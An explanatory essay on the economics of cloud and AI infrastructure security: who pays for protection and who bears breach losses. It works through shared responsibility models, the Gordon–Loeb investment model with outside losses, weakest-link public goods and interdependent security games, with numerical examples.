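# Who pays for security and who bears the breach: incentives and externalities in shared cloud and AI computing

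## Shared computing and who bears the cost of a breach

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over a network. The company that runs the computers is the provider, and customers who share its infrastructure are tenants. The provider decides how much to spend on keeping intruders out and isolating tenants from one another. When that protection fails, tenants and the people whose records they hold bear much of the damage, and sometimes so do people who never dealt with either company. The economics of information security, a field that dates from about 2000, studies whether this split leads to too little protection. The question first arose for banks and personal computers, and it now also applies to AI developers, some of which rent the machines they use to train and run their models.

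### What a cloud provider sells

The usual definition of cloud computing comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) describes a shared pool of networks, servers, storage and software that customers use on demand, while the provider meters each customer's use. The provider assigns and reassigns machines as demand changes. A customer may be able to choose the country or data center, but generally does not know exactly where its work is running.

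Pooling servers saves money because customers' demand peaks at different times. Suppose a toy retailer needs 100 servers in December and 20 in every other month, while a tax adviser needs 100 in April and 20 otherwise. If each buys its own, they need 200 in total, but a provider serving both needs only 120.

Security also has economies of scale. Microsoft tells customers that organizations running their own data centers probably leave some security tasks undone because they lack resources, and that a provider can take over many of those tasks. Microsoft sells the service it recommends, but its argument is reasonable because a team that fixes a flaw in the provider's software fixes it for every tenant at once, though a mistake by that team also affects them all.

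What tenants share depends on the service. On an ordinary cloud server, a program called a hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, and each tenant uses its own as if it were a whole computer. Tenants also share storage systems, network equipment and the management software the provider uses to create, monitor and delete their machines. For clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, describe three typical networks. One connects the servers to the internet and to storage, one carries the heavy traffic between GPUs, and one lets the provider reinstall operating systems and monitor temperatures and power. Providers of such clusters often give tenants whole physical servers with no hypervisor, so tenants mainly share the networks and the management system. In both arrangements, the provider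 builds most of the technical barriers, called isolation, that keep one tenant from seeing or affecting another.

### Companies that are provider and tenant at once

A hyperscaler is one of the few very large general cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A GPU cloud, or neocloud, mainly rents out AI chips. CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe were the largest when Patel and Nishball wrote, and they also counted a couple of dozen smaller firms with little capacity and little experience running data centers. An inference provider runs trained AI models and sells their answers to users. An AI developer trains the models. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

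One company often fills several of these roles. Microsoft has its own data centers worldwide, but it was also renting about $200 million of GPU computing a month from GPU clouds in late 2024, according to Patel and Nishball. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells their answers, so it is an inference provider. It is also a tenant of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. The SpaceX agreement is for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which takes the figure from SpaceX's prospectus. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Anthropic also committed about $45 billion to the GPU cloud Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026.

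Tenants differ greatly in how much influence they have over their provider. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that in the quarter that ended in September 2026, a single customer accounted for 30% of CoreWeave's revenue and another for 33% of Nebius's. A tenant of that size can press its provider on security in ways that a start-up renting eight chips cannot.

These roles can also form a chain. A hospital might buy a note-taking program from a software company. The software company pays an inference provider to run an AI model, and the inference provider rents chips from a GPU cloud. Each company chooses its own level of protection. The hospital has a contract only with the software company, and its patients have no contract with any of these companies.

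### The shared responsibility model

Providers publish statements, called shared responsibility models, of which security tasks are theirs and which are the customer's. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. The division of tasks depends on which of three kinds of service the customer buys.

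With rented machines (infrastructure as a service), the provider secures the building, the hardware and the hypervisor. The tenant is responsible for everything it installs on top, so it must update its operating system and repair its applications. It must also configure the firewall that the provider supplies. Software updates are split in the same way. Amazon, for example, patches the host, while the tenant patches the operating system that runs on it.

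With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system, and the tenant brings a program or some data. The tenant still has to secure its own application and decide who may use it. Amazon's storage service S3 divides the work similarly. Amazon runs the infrastructure, and the customer chooses the encryption options and permissions. A customer that sets the permissions too loosely can expose its files even when Amazon's infrastructure works as designed.

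Customers have the least to manage when they use finished software, such as web-based email, known as software as a service. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the provider manages everything except data, devices, accounts and identities. The customer remains responsible for those under every kind of service.

AI adds new assets to protect, including model weights. According to Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, a developer that rents bare machines must secure its own model's weights, and the cloud provider is generally not responsible for flaws in a model the customer chose to run. The provider must still isolate the developer from other customers. The safety of the weights therefore depends on both companies, and a failure by either can expose them.

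The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), tries to divide responsibility more finely. It distinguishes the company that trains a model from those that serve it, supply the platform and build the application, and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component. Its worked example is a customer-service chatbot that an attacker tricks, through planted text, into revealing personal data. The model's maker is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such tricks, the platform provider for the isolation that limits the spread, the application's developer for letting the chatbot reach the data, and the deploying organization for classifying the data properly. CoSAI expects these parties to blame one another if responsibility isn't divided this way.

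The lines remain blurry in places. The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, warns that these agreements leave much open to interpretation, and CoSAI's own summary matrix labels the platform layer of a rented machine both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". (A fuller breakdown in its appendix gives the operating system and the model-serving software to the customer, and the hardware, storage and network to the provider.)

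A list of security tasks does not settle who pays when someone neglects one. CoSAI's framework assigns accountability but explicitly leaves liability and remedies to law and contracts. *Cloud Security and the Shared Responsibility Model* (Center for Internet Security, 2020) repeats a forecast by the research firm Gartner that at least 95% of cloud security failures through 2022 would be the customer's fault. The quoted passage gives no count of incidents to support the forecast, and whether a failure counts as the customer's fault depends on how the provider divided the responsibilities. Even when a cloud customer is clearly at fault, its own customers may bear the loss.

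### The economics of security

Before cloud computing was common, economists and computer scientists had begun to study the gap between who protects a system and who bears the losses when protection fails. In the early 1990s Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed that American banks spent less on security than British banks although they carried more of the liability for card fraud, and he could not explain why. Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics* that the economist Hal Varian, whom he met in May 2000, suggested that British liability rules had made the banks careless. Their conversations contributed to a paper that Anderson presented to about 17 people in December 2001 and to the first workshop on the subject, held at Berkeley in June 2002. Anderson did not claim to be the first to raise the problem, since a US National Research Council report had pointed to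 market failure in security in 1991.

Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* opens by comparing how countries handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. From this and other cases, Anderson came to expect trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. Five years later, Anderson and Moore went further in *The Economics of Information Security*, arguing that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does.

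The evidence for that claim consists of cases and models rather than a tally of failures by cause, so "at least as often" is a judgment. The bank comparison is also limited, because it covers only a handful of countries whose banks differed in other respects, and it cannot isolate the effect of the liability rule. But it does show that a security budget is a poor measure of protection, since the British banks spent more on security and got less protection.

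Anderson and Moore call what happened in the British banks moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss and cannot observe the care taken. A cloud provider is susceptible to moral hazard when its contract contains a liability cap, which limits what it must pay for losses it causes. Suppose the provider delays an urgent update to its management software. The tenants cannot see the delay, and they will bear most of the loss if an intruder breaks in before the update is installed. If they could see such delays, they could write a deadline into the contract.

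An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it, whether or not anything is concealed. Anderson and Moore compare insecure machines on the internet to air pollution. An example from GPU clouds involves no intruder. Patel and Nishball describe, and advise against, a layout for the network between GPUs that saves 34.8% of that network's cost but causes congestion, so tenants' traffic slows their neighbors' work. The usual benchmark does not readily reveal the problem, so a customer could test the cluster and sign a contract before discovering it. In *The Misaligned Incentives for Cloud Security*, published on the blog Schneier on Security in 2021, Bruce Schneier and Trey Herr argued that security is largely an externality for cloud companies because their users bear most of the losses from breaches. This is true only to the extent that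 the losses do not return to the provider. Tenants return some of them when they leave a provider they distrust or demand a lower price from it, but a patient whose records leak can do neither.

Some protection is a public good, meaning that one party's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be excluded. For example, when someone fixes a flaw in free, open-source software that many clouds run, every provider can install the fix, whether or not it helped find the flaw. This encourages free riding, which is spending less on protection because others' spending also protects you. A small GPU cloud might never search the shared software for flaws because it reasonably expects a hyperscaler to do so.

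Varian illustrated the same problem with computer owners. Anderson reports his example that they might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but be unwilling to pay $1 to stop those machines from being used in attacks on Amazon or Microsoft. The sums are illustrative, and Anderson and Moore's retelling uses $20 instead of $100. Varian proposed charging the cost of such attacks to the operators of the networks they came from, who could then press their users to install protection or supply it themselves.

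### Who pays and who loses in four kinds of failure

In the table, private loss is the part of a breach's cost that falls on the party deciding on protection, and outside loss is the part that falls on everyone else. "Pays" refers to the party that chooses and initially funds the protection, although tenants eventually cover some of a provider's costs through rent.

| Failure | Who pays for protection | Private loss | Outside loss |
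|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's isolation fails | The provider | Repairs, refunds, departing tenants, any damages its contracts allow | Tenants whose data or models leak, and those tenants' own customers |
| A tenant misconfigures its account | The tenant; the provider pays for safe default settings and warnings | The tenant's clean-up, fines and lost business | People whose records the tenant held |
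| A shared supplier's software is flawed | The supplier; each provider pays to test and update it | The supplier's repair work and lost sales | Many providers at the same time, with their tenants and the tenants' customers |
| An AI developer's systems are breached | The developer, and its cloud provider for the layers below | Lost trade secrets, lost sales, repairs | Users whose conversations leak, and anyone harmed by what a thief does with a copied model |

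Some real cases fit more than one row of the table. Schneier and Herr attribute the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed tens of millions of customer records, to a weakness in Amazon's cloud made worse by the bank's trouble configuring a complex service. If they are right, both companies' decisions contributed to the breach, and the people whose Social Security numbers leaked had no part in those decisions.

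The gap between who makes the decisions and who bears the losses is widest in the supplier's row. Anderson and Moore observed in 2006 that software vendors had so far passed most of the risk in their products on to others. A cloud provider that installs such a product is itself a customer with limited means of inspecting it, and the provider's tenants may not know the product is there.

The gap between the developer's loss and the loss to others is harder to measure when model weights are stolen. The developer still has the weights after they are copied and can keep selling its model, so its own loss is mainly the advantage that rivals gain from the copy. The loss to others depends on what the model can do and who holds the copy, and it may fall years later on people who have never used the developer's products.

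## How a provider's own calculation leaves security too low

A provider that disregards other people's losses will spend less on security than one that counts them. The gap depends on how much each extra dollar reduces the risk and how the losses divide between the provider and everyone else. Most work on the question starts from the model in Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), which covers a single company and only that company's losses. Later work added the losses of outsiders.

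### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb consider a company deciding how much extra to spend, over a single period, on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. The potential loss, L, is the probability of an attack multiplied by what a successful one would cost the company. If an attack has a 50% chance of happening this year and success would cost $800,000, L is $400,000. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. If v is 0.64, the company's expected loss with no extra spending is v times L, or $256,000.

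In the model, the company cannot deter attacks, but it can make them less likely to succeed. If it spends z dollars, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v), which Gordon and Loeb call the security breach probability. They assume that every extra dollar lowers this probability, but by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. The first dollars might pay for two-step logins, and later ones for a search for obscure flaws.

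The net benefit of spending z on security is the expected loss avoided minus the money spent, or [v − S(z, v)]L − z. It is greatest when one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Beyond that point, each additional dollar reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar, so the company is better off keeping the money and accepting the remaining risk. Even a company that bears all the damage therefore stops well short of perfect security.

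Calculating the best level of spending requires a specific formula for S. One of the two families that Gordon and Loeb analyze is S = v / (αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. If α = 0.00001 and β = 1, the first $100,000 halves the breach probability, and the second $100,000 only brings it down to a third of its original level. The best spending is then (√(αvL) − 1) / α, which is $60,000 for the company above. Spending that amount lowers its breach probability from 64% to 40% and its expected loss from $256,000 to $160,000, a saving of $96,000. The first dollar reduces the expected loss by $2.56, but the reduction per dollar falls to $1 by the last.

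The second family, S = v^(αz + 1), describes systems that are very expensive to protect when highly vulnerable. With the same α and L, Gordon and Loeb calculate that extra spending pays only when v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Less vulnerable systems have little risk to remove, and for more vulnerable ones each dollar removes too little risk to justify spending it. A provider following this rule might spend nothing more on its most exposed old system, even though tenants still depend on it.

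### Adding the losses of outsiders

Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou (2015) extended the model by adding everyone else's loss to the company's own. A dollar still buys the same reduction in breach probability, but the reduction is worth more because it also lowers other people's expected losses.

Their example uses the figures above. Suppose the company is a provider, and its tenants and their customers would together lose as much as it would. The total potential loss is then $800,000, and the spending that is best for everyone is $126,274. The provider still spends $60,000. One calculation in the 2015 paper misprints that $60,000 as $66,274, which is the size of the shortfall. At $60,000, spending another dollar would save the provider one dollar and its tenants and their customers another dollar in total, but the provider has no reason to spend it because it would only get its own dollar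 back.

The table repeats the calculation for larger outside losses, holding the provider's own potential loss at $400,000.

| Outside loss as a multiple of private loss | Best spending for everyone | Breach probability at that spending | Shortfall if the provider spends $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | 40% | None |
| 1 | $126,274 | 28% | 52% |
| 4 | $257,771 | 18% | 77% |
| 9 | $405,964 | 13% | 85% |

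In the bottom row, the provider spends about 85% too little. Another $346,000 would reduce everyone's expected losses by about $1.09 million, but only a tenth of that would go to the provider. The ninefold ratio is illustrative and was not measured at any cloud provider.

The provider spends too little under any formula for S in which extra spending reduces the risk, but the size of the shortfall depends on the formula. Under the second family, with the same v, α and losses, the provider would spend about $30,000, while the best spending at a ninefold ratio would be about $546,000, a shortfall of 95%.

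*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that choose how much AI to deploy and how much to spend defending it. Counting losses to outsiders again multiplies the loss term, and the best response can include deploying less AI, or in some cases none. A cloud provider can likewise withdraw a risky service or spend more on guarding it.

The US government's Council of Economic Advisers accepted the general argument in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), which concluded that externalities lead firms to "rationally underinvest" in security. The provider in the example has calculated its own interest correctly and still underinvests, so better advice about its own risks would not close the gap.

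### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb also proved that, for both of their families, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without extra protection. (The number e is about 2.718.)

In the simplest case to work through, each dollar spent on security removes the same fraction, k, of the remaining risk. The company stops when its remaining expected loss is 1/k, because at that point another dollar saves only a dollar. If the initial expected loss is vL, the company spends ln(kvL)/k dollars. As a share of vL, that is ln(x)/x, where x is kvL, and this share is at most 1/e, or about 37%. At that maximum, the company spends 37% of its original expected loss, still expects to lose another 37%, and saves the remaining 26%. Some formulas have a lower ceiling. It is 25% for the formula in the worked example, where the company spends $60,000, about 23% of its $256,000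 expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every breach function that meets their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He started with a curve in which protection becomes complete once the company has spent a certain sum, then adjusted it to fit the original assumptions, and found cases where the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped a requirement about the curve's smoothness, the best spending approached 100%. A company that expects to lose $256,000, for example, would pay $250,000 for a measure that removed the whole risk if no cheaper measure helped much.

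Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the ceiling holds again if the breach function is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar never removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the one before. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Baryshnikov with an independent proof and notes that both of Gordon and Loeb's families of breach functions meet this condition. Lelarge also explains why the condition might hold in practice. If one protection stops half of all attacks and an unrelated one stops half of the rest, a quarter get through. If a company buys the best-value protections first, later dollars remove smaller percentages of the remaining risk.

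Some protections, however, depend on each other. If an intruder can reach a tenant's data by two routes, closing one may achieve little until the provider closes the other, and then the second payment removes more risk than the first. Willemson points out that we have no reason to assume either of the original families of curves matches any real system. The 37% ceiling therefore holds only for certain curves, and a provider would need evidence about its own defenses before using it as a budget rule.

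When outside losses are counted, the best spending for everyone is at most 37% of the total expected loss, an amount that can exceed the provider's entire expected loss. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, find that this can happen once outside losses pass 172% of private ones. In the worked example, whose formula has a lower ceiling, the best spending passes the provider's entire expected loss of $256,000 when outside losses are about four times its own. A provider counting only its own losses would not spend that much, because doing nothing would be cheaper.

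### The case that providers already have strong incentives

Many people in the industry think providers already have strong incentives to invest in security. Rich Mogull (2015), in *The Economics of Cloud Security*, argued that cloud providers have "massive" financial reasons to be more secure than their customers. He wrote that security is one of the top three obstacles to winning business, so a provider must demonstrate it to grow. He also argued that a major failure would drive customers away and could be an "existential event" for the provider.

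Mogull contrasted this with a company that runs its own computers, where the business unit responsible for a breach almost never pays for it because the money comes from a central budget. Competitors and product deadlines therefore take precedence over security. The separation between who makes the decisions and who bears the losses, which makes providers spend too little on security, also exists within the customer's own company. Moving to a cloud hands the security work to a company whose sales depend on doing it well.

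He thought the incentive was strongest for providers that rent machines to large businesses, and weaker for those selling tools to developers or serving small customers. He called finished software "pretty much the Wild West". Dropbox, for example, had a string of public failures before it made security a priority and sought business customers. By the same reasoning, a new GPU cloud selling cheap computing to start-ups would have a weaker incentive than a hyperscaler selling to banks.

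Mogull returned to the argument in *The Cloud Shared Irresponsibilities Model* (2024), wondering whether his theory would stand after several security incidents at Microsoft and a critical report from a US government review board. But he also described another way that providers bear losses, which is that the public blames them even for their customers' mistakes. When attackers took data belonging to Ticketmaster and Santander from accounts at the data company Snowflake, Snowflake said that the customers had relied on single-step logins. Mogull thought the episode hurt Snowflake even though it had done nothing wrong. He expected such blame to push providers toward safer default settings and cheaper security features.

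Mogull's own examples give the theory mixed support. After the Capital One breach, Amazon introduced safer defaults that he says could have greatly reduced or eliminated the risk of the bank's mistakes. This fits his claim that blame changes behavior, but the protection came after the loss. He is lenient about the delay because failures are hard to foresee and extra security steps irritate cloud customers.

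### The ratio of outside to private loss

Both sides can accept the arithmetic of the Gordon–Loeb model while disagreeing about how large outside losses are compared with the provider's own. Mogull's "existential event" amounts to a claim that the provider's own loss is very large, so outside losses are a small multiple of it. Schneier and Herr's view that users bear most of the losses implies a large multiple.

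Lost business, which the basic calculation leaves out, strengthens Mogull's side. When a tenant moves to a rival, the rival gains the profit the provider loses, so society may lose little. The provider still fears the loss, and that fear can lead it to spend as if it counted the outside losses it ignores. In the bottom row of the table, outsiders stand to lose $3.6 million. If the provider also stood to lose $3.6 million of profit to rivals, it would weigh $4 million in total and choose the best spending, about $406,000, on its own. If it stood to lose more than that, it would spend too much. Evidence about customers and share prices is needed to tell whether tenants leave in such numbers.

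The threat of ruin is a limited incentive for security. It applies mainly to breaches that affect most tenants at once, and a failure that exposes only one small tenant will not destroy a hyperscaler. A company's owners also generally cannot lose more than the company is worth. If a breach would bankrupt a GPU cloud worth $50 million and cost its tenants $500 million, the tenants would lose ten times as much as the owners.

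The ratio has rarely been measured. The best measurement comes from the NotPetya attack of June 2017, which was not a cloud breach. The malicious software spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight listed companies that it hit directly, including Maersk, FedEx and Merck. The eight companies reported costs totaling about $1.8 billion, and their customers lost $7.3 billion by a conservative estimate, or four times as much. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most, and a tenant that cannot easily move its work is in the same position. At a ratio of four, the provider in the worked example spends 77% too little.

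The Council of Economic Advisers gives figures for another case, the 2014 breach at the retailer Home Depot. Home Depot lost roughly $300 million. A credit union association's estimate implies that the issuers of the 56 million exposed payment cards spent about $440 million reimbursing fraud and replacing cards, or about 1.5 times as much. That multiple is rough because it uses a trade group's estimate of $8 a card and leaves out the shoppers' own time and trouble. The two figures may also overlap, since some of Home Depot's $300 million may have gone to the card issuers in legal settlements.

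These cases make it plausible that outsiders lose more than the firm itself in a serious failure. But they are not enough to estimate the figure for a cloud provider, because its tenants may be more or less able to switch than Merck's or Home Depot's customers were.

Mogull's claim that providers protect data better than their customers would can hold even when the ratio is high. Suppose a tenant runs its own servers and faces the same $400,000 potential loss, but each dollar buys it half as much protection because it lacks the provider's scale. It would spend about $26,000 and have a breach probability of 57%. The provider, counting only its own losses, reaches 40%, but with outside losses nine times its own, the best level for everyone would be 13%. A comparison with customers' own data centers can therefore show that the cloud is safer without showing that providers spend enough on security.

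### What the model assumes

To make this calculation, the provider has to know how likely attacks are, how often they will succeed and how much each dollar of protection helps. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to find the first two, and that very large losses are also hard to estimate. The worked example gives precise dollar figures only because its inputs are assumed.

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets because they assume a risk-neutral company. Such a company treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equal to a certain loss of $1 million. A company less willing to risk its survival would spend more on security. The exclusion matters most for stolen model weights, where the harm to outsiders could be far larger than anything in the example.

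The model also covers only one period, while equipment and staff skills last for years. Krutilla and colleagues treat protection as an asset that wears out gradually and has to earn a return, and they find that the efficient level is higher than in the one-period version. If the asset loses 30% of its value each year and the provider requires a 10% return, the provider in the worked example would maintain about $153,000 of protection, at a cost of about $46,000 a year. With ninefold outside losses, the best level would be $700,000, still far more than the provider would choose. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each attack temporarily makes another more likely. In its simulations, a company does better by adjusting its spending as attacks arrive than by fixing a budget in advance.

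The model also holds the probability of an attack fixed, whereas real attackers respond to defenses. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker who uses AI to wear down the defender's protections, and finds that the best level of spending is then higher than in Gordon and Loeb's model. But he also argues that if attackers move on to someone else, companies may spend too much on defending themselves and too little on sharing information about attacks, which helps everyone. When a provider's new defenses send an intruder to a rival, its own tenants are safer but the rival's are worse off. Bono presents this argument as a conjecture and has not formally derived it for many defenders. Still, it narrows the case for higher spending to measures that prevent harm, since a measure that only diverts an attack may save outsiders nothing.

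Finally, only one company makes decisions in the model, but a tenant's safety often depends on several. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows that in a network where a breach at one institution can spread to others, each institution guards only against the harm that eventually returns to it.

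## How the least careful party can set the security of all

If an intruder can reach a hospital's patient records through the hospital or any of the three companies behind its note-taking program, neglect at one of the four exposes the records even if the other three are careful. In other parts of a cloud, one company's security work can fully replace another's. Economists have modeled both situations and found that they differ in how much protection is missing and whose behavior would have to change.

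### Three ways that efforts combine

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) classified public goods by how individual contributions combine into what everyone receives. In his main example, as retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the inhabitants of a low-lying island each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island. Varian applied the same classification to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*.

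| Case | What safety depends on | Example in a cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of everyone's efforts | Several providers search the same open-source hypervisor for flaws, and every hour of searching helps all of them |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort | Several companies hold the same records, and an intruder enters through the least protected one |
| Best shot | The highest effort | Several providers write a fix for the same flaw, and all of them install the best one |

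Many real systems mix these cases. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) points out that a weakest-link case for the defenders is also a best-shot case for the attacker, who needs only one opening while the defenders have to guard them all.

In Varian's model, each party chooses its effort, pays a fixed cost per unit, and receives a benefit if the system stays secure. Suppose three companies each value a secure system at 10. Effort costs two of them 1 per unit, and it costs the third, a small GPU cloud with no security team, 4 per unit. The system stays secure with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the effort that counts. One unit of effort gives a 63% chance of security, and two units give 86%.

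A company that considers only itself adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. At effort x, the extra benefit per unit is 10e^(−x), so the low-cost company would stop at x = ln 10, or about 2.30, where the probability of success is 0.90. The high-cost company would stop at x = ln 2.5, or about 0.92, where the probability is 0.60.

Under weakest-link security, the small GPU cloud, which has the highest costs, therefore holds everyone to a probability of 0.60. The other two only match its effort, because anything extra would be wasted. Another unit of effort from everyone costs the group 6 and brings in 30e^(−x). The two are equal at a probability of 0.80, which is the best level for the group as a whole. Moving from 0.60 to 0.80 would leave the small GPU cloud 0.77 worse off and the other two 2.61 better off between them. They could pay it to improve and still come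 out ahead, provided they could check that it did the work.

Under total effort, the small GPU cloud does nothing. The two low-cost companies supply 2.30 units between them and reach 0.90, while the best probability for the group is 0.967. The company with the most to gain per dollar of effort sets the level of security here, whereas under weakest-link security it is the company with the least to gain. (Varian also shows that the two cases call for different liability rules.)

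In this model, best-shot security gives the same figures as total effort because each unit of effort costs the same as the last and one low-cost company can provide all the effort in either case. Hirshleifer's more general analysis found that under-provision is worse under best shot than under total effort, and considerably milder under weakest link.

### When the weakest-link gap disappears

If each of the three companies pays 1 per unit of effort, the weakest-link gap disappears. Each company stops at 0.90. Another unit from everyone would cost the group 3 and bring in 30e^(−x), so 0.90 is also the best level for the group. Each company pays a third of the cost and receives a third of the benefit, so its incentives match the group's. Under total effort the gap remains, because a company that adds a unit pays for all of it but receives only a third of the benefit.

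A weakest link is therefore not evidence of under-investment. The gap in the example comes from the difference in costs, and differences in how much companies value security would also create one. Even the best level is lower under weakest-link security, at 0.80 against 0.967 in the example, because every company must work to improve it. A chain of companies may have mediocre security because better security would cost more than it is worth.

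But the gap disappears only if we count the three companies' losses alone. If patients and other outsiders also stand to lose 30 in total, the best probability rises from 0.90 to 0.95, but the companies still have no reason to go beyond 0.90. The outside losses in the Gordon–Loeb model therefore still matter, however evenly the companies share their own costs.

Larger groups are also more likely to include a company with high costs. Suppose a fourth company, which pays 8 per unit, joins the original three. Under weakest-link security, the probability of success falls from 0.60 to 0.20, although the best level for the four is 0.65. Under total effort, the newcomer does no harm, since the others were not relying on it. Varian concludes that if members' costs vary at random, adding members makes a system more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link.

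### Expectations and multiple equilibria

The weakest-link figures above assume that the companies reach the best of many possible outcomes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no company would gain by changing only its own. Under weakest-link security, any level of effort from zero up to the high-cost company's limit is an equilibrium if all the companies choose it. If each company expects the others to do nothing, it does best by also doing nothing, even when all three have low costs.

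The worst of these equilibria can be much worse than the best possible outcome. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, measure this gap with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost of the worst equilibrium, counting both breaches and protection, divided by the lowest possible total cost. When all three companies have a cost of 1, the ratio is about 1.2 under total effort. Under weakest-link security, it is 3.0 if nobody makes any effort and 1.0 if everyone expects the best. Lelarge similarly concludes that in large networks, aligning everyone's incentives to protect themselves typically creates a coordination problem with a very high price of anarchy.

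Varian thinks the best equilibrium is the likely outcome because every party prefers it. He also shows that it is the only outcome if the parties move in turn and can see earlier choices, since the first party has no reason to choose a low level of security if it knows the next will match a higher one. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed the predicted pattern in experiments where people moved in sequence, with the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. When people had to choose at the same time, they made only partial progress toward the ideal.

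Cloud companies can seldom see how well the others protect themselves, which makes their case harder. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, studied weakest-link groups whose members know only their own costs. They found several equilibria, and even the best was inefficient. Binding promises could help. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), parties commit in advance to match the lowest investment among the others, which can support the outcome in which everyone invests heavily. Such a promise is useful only if the others can verify the investment.

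Security can be worse when one party sees the other's choice before acting. Under total effort, suppose two companies value a flaw-free hypervisor at 10 each, and searching for flaws costs one of them 1 per unit and the other 2. If they choose simultaneously, the low-cost company does all the searching, and the probability that the hypervisor is flaw-free reaches 0.90. If the low-cost company can announce first that it won't search, the other company will search alone, but only until the probability reaches 0.80. The low-cost company then gets a benefit of 8 without searching, which is more than the 6.70 it would net by doing the searching itself.

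### Kunreuther and Heal's interdependent security game

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) modeled a group in which each party chooses whether to protect itself and one party's failure can spread to the others. Their main example was airlines deciding whether to screen bags. An airline that screens its own passengers' luggage can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. The same model applies to computers on a shared network.

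In a simple example, two tenants' machines share a network. Without protection, each tenant has a 0.2 probability of a direct breach from outside and a 0.1 probability of passing an infection to the other. A breach costs the victim 1,000 however it happens, and a second one does no further damage. Protection stops all direct breaches but no infections from the neighbor, because the network lets internal traffic through unchecked.

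If the neighbor protects itself, an unprotected tenant expects to lose 0.2 × 1,000, or 200. Protection removes that loss, so it is worth buying at any cost below 200.

If its neighbor is unprotected, a tenant without protection expects to lose 200 from direct breaches and another 0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 80, from infections that occur without a direct breach. With protection, it expects to lose only 0.1 × 1,000, or 100, from infections. Protection therefore reduces the expected loss from 280 to 100 and is worth buying only if it costs less than 180. This is 20 less than the expected loss from direct breaches because there is a 2% chance that both a direct breach and an infection would occur, in which case the tenant would lose 1,000 even with protection.

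Kunreuther and Heal set the cost of protection at 185. Each tenant's expected total cost is then as follows.

| | Neighbor protects itself | Neighbor does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant protects itself | 185 | 285 |
| Tenant does not | 200 | 280 |

Each tenant does best by copying the other, so both protecting and neither protecting are equilibria, although neither protecting costs each of them 95 more. When protection costs between 180 and 200, a credible assurance that the neighbor will protect itself is enough to lead a tenant to do the same.

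When protection costs between 200 and 280, assuring each tenant that the other will buy it is not enough. Both would be better off if both bought protection, but each would save money by dropping its own, whatever the other did. This prisoner's dilemma covers a range of costs four times as wide as the coordination problem, which runs from 180 to 200. Below 180 both tenants buy protection without any help, and above 280 protection costs more than it is worth to the two of them combined.

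With more neighbors, the incentive to buy protection can shrink much further. On a computer network, a single infected machine can infect all the others, so a protected tenant with k unprotected neighbors escapes infection with probability 0.9^k. Protection is then worth buying only if it costs less than 200 × 0.9^k.

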